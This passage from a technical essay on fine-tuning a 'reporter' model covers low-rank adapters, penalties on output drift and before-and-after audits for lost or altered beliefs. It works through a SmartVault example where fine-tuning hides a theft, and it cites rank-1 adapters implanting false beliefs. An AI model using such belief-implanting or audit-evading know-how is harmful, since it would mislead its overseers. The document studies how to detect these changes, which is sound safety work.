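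Longer training doesn't reliably prevent unsupported claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased as the explanations became more useful, and proposed a training signal that slows the increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by other means, but found that extended training made some auditing scores worse.

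*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also questions what the reconstruction score indicates about individual claims. It proposes training the target to be easier to decode, which means the predictor is no longer fixed. It measures the resulting damage to the target by the rise in prediction loss on held-out text, which can easily fail to show that a rare fact has been lost.

### Low-rank adapters

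*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, then measured forgetting by how well the models still did on general tests.

| Training material | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | Adapter's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.545 | 0.617 | 256 |
| Code, instructions | 0.414 | 0.509 | 64 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.613 | 0.616 | 256 |
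| Mathematics, instructions | 0.559 | 0.567 | 256 |

The adapters reduced forgetting considerably when training on code but hardly at all when training on mathematics, where a high-rank adapter caused almost as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. Instruction training, which is closer to training a reporter, caused more forgetting than continued pretraining, and longer training made the forgetting worse.

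*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well, and found that those trained with adapters lost less of their original ability to predict text than those that were fully fine-tuned. This suggests that adapters don't forget less only because they learn less. But at a higher learning rate in a small model, the adapter forgot more than full fine-tuning did.

A rank-1 update shows why a low rank can't guarantee much. It adds $\Delta W = b\,a^\top$ to a weight matrix, so an input $x$ produces the extra output

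$$\Delta W x = (a\cdot x)\,b.$$

The update leaves the layer's output unchanged only for inputs with $a\cdot x = 0$. For every other input, it shifts the output along $b$, and training can make $a$ and $b$ arbitrarily long. Rank therefore limits the number of directions in which the output can move, but not how far it moves or how many facts the update affects. If all questions about capitals share a component, a single direction can disturb all of them. Slocum and colleagues' rank-1 adapters, which implanted false beliefs after ten passes, are consistent with this.

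*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) reaches a compatible conclusion from a simplified model of attention. In this model, the network seems to switch from remembering to forgetting once the update exceeds a certain size, and also as the network gets deeper.

Developers can add a penalty on the adapter's weights that is heavier for changes that sample data marks as important to the model's old abilities. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a plain adapter lost a substantial amount of performance on the original material, and the penalty prevented about 4 percentage points of that loss. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting but also reduced or slowed learning, and sample data that covered more subjects protected the model better. This suggests that a developer who wants to protect beliefs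 about camera tampering should include tampering in the sample data.

All these studies score broad abilities, not particular facts.

### Keeping the model's outputs close to the original

Penalties on output drift let the weights move freely as long as the model's answers stay similar. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this drift largely determines how much a model forgets. Write $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ for the original model's probability of answering $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the fine-tuned model's. The divergence, averaged over prompts from the new task, is

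$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

One study found that models forget less when they are trained by reinforcement learning on their own current answers than when they are trained by supervised fine-tuning to similar performance on the new task. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning of this kind favouring solutions near the original model.

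Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 to two acceptable answers to a question, and 0.2 to a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning that rewards both acceptable answers could change these to about 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01, a divergence of 0.43 nats from the original model. Supervised training that always shows the second answer could change them to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, a divergence of 2.74 nats. Both trained models would be right 99% of the time, but the second would have moved much further from the original.

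*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to learning from demonstrations. The same model serves as teacher and student, but only the teacher has a demonstration in its prompt. Because the student trains on its own answers, it stays closer to its existing behavior. Models trained this way learned new skills and facts better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and forgot less. Kaplan and colleagues' version, which uses a frozen earlier copy of the model as the teacher, also protected facts that were absent from training.

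A reporter's honest answers may have to differ from the original model's. If the original model gives the answers people expect about the diamond, a penalty on output drift pushes the reporter to do the same. A frozen predictor with a separate decoder avoids this conflict, because the decoder's answers can change freely without changing the predictor. If the labels are wrong, staying close to the original only limits how the model fits the error.

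### Why small drift on tested questions isn't enough

The divergence covers only the prompts that developers measure. Suppose a SmartVault model judges whether the diamond is in place from two clues, $f$ from the footage and $s$ from a weight sensor under the pedestal. It adds them up as $2f + 2s$, and gives the diamond a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2f+2s)}}$$

of being there. In every easy case the clues agree. Both are 1 when the diamond is present and −1 when it is gone.

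Now suppose fine-tuning changes the sum to $4f$, so that the model ignores the sensor. In the easy cases, the total is still 4 or −4, so every answer keeps the same probability and $D$ is exactly zero. If a thief fakes the footage, $f = 1$, but the sensor strongly indicates a theft, with $s = -3$. The original model's total is then −4, which gives a 2% probability that the diamond is there, while the fine-tuned model's total is 4, which gives 98%.

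Training on the easy cases alone does not push this tiny network toward such a change. In a large network, other pressures could produce one, and measurements on easy cases would not detect it. A low average divergence can also hide a large change on one measured question, just as average prediction loss can hide that the model has lost a rare fact.

The link between drift and forgetting is still useful for choosing a training method, because it held across the experiments in *RL's Razor*. But a correlation with general performance doesn't limit how much any one belief can change.

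### Checking the model before and after

Developers who let training change the predictor should keep the original model and compare it with the trained one. They can first choose facts that the original answers reliably when asked repeatedly, and leave those facts out of the reporter's training. Asking the original the same questions twice shows how many answers change by chance.

The number of facts tested determines how small a loss the comparison can detect. If developers draw $n$ facts at random and find none lost, they can be 95% confident that the share lost is below about $3/n$. They need about 300 facts for a limit of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. The limit applies only to the kind of fact they sampled, so testing facts about capitals gives little evidence about whether the model has lost knowledge of tampering.

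Developers should also test each fact with implied questions, such as which city houses the Australian parliament, and with two probes trained on other subjects. One probe is fitted to the original model and then applied to the fine-tuned model, and the other is fitted to the fine-tuned model itself. In the table, a probe "works" if it still gives the original answer a higher truth score than its replacement.

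| Direct answer | Implied answers | Old probe | New probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | Works | Works | The model reports the fact differently |
| Changed | Unchanged | Fails | Works | The report and the internal representation both changed |
| Changed | Changed | Fails | Fails | The model's knowledge changed, or it can no longer reach the fact |
| Unchanged | Changed | Works | Works | The model kept the answer but no longer draws the same conclusions from it |

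Retraining on unrelated facts can help resolve the case in the third row. Real results will often be less clear, and a new probe can fail because it had too few examples.

A decoder can help auditors look for changes that nobody thought to test for. Karvonen and colleagues gave their decoder, called an oracle, the difference between an original model's activations and a fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompt. An auditor using the oracle's descriptions could typically identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. Oracles often produce false descriptions, so these need to be checked by asking the fine-tuned model direct questions.

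The comparison also works when nobody knows the right answer. Developers can show the original and fine-tuned models the same suspicious footage and compare their predictions and probe results. If the original's activations suggest a theft and the fine-tuned model's don't, something changed during training, and the developers have a reason to inspect the vault before they trust the reporter.
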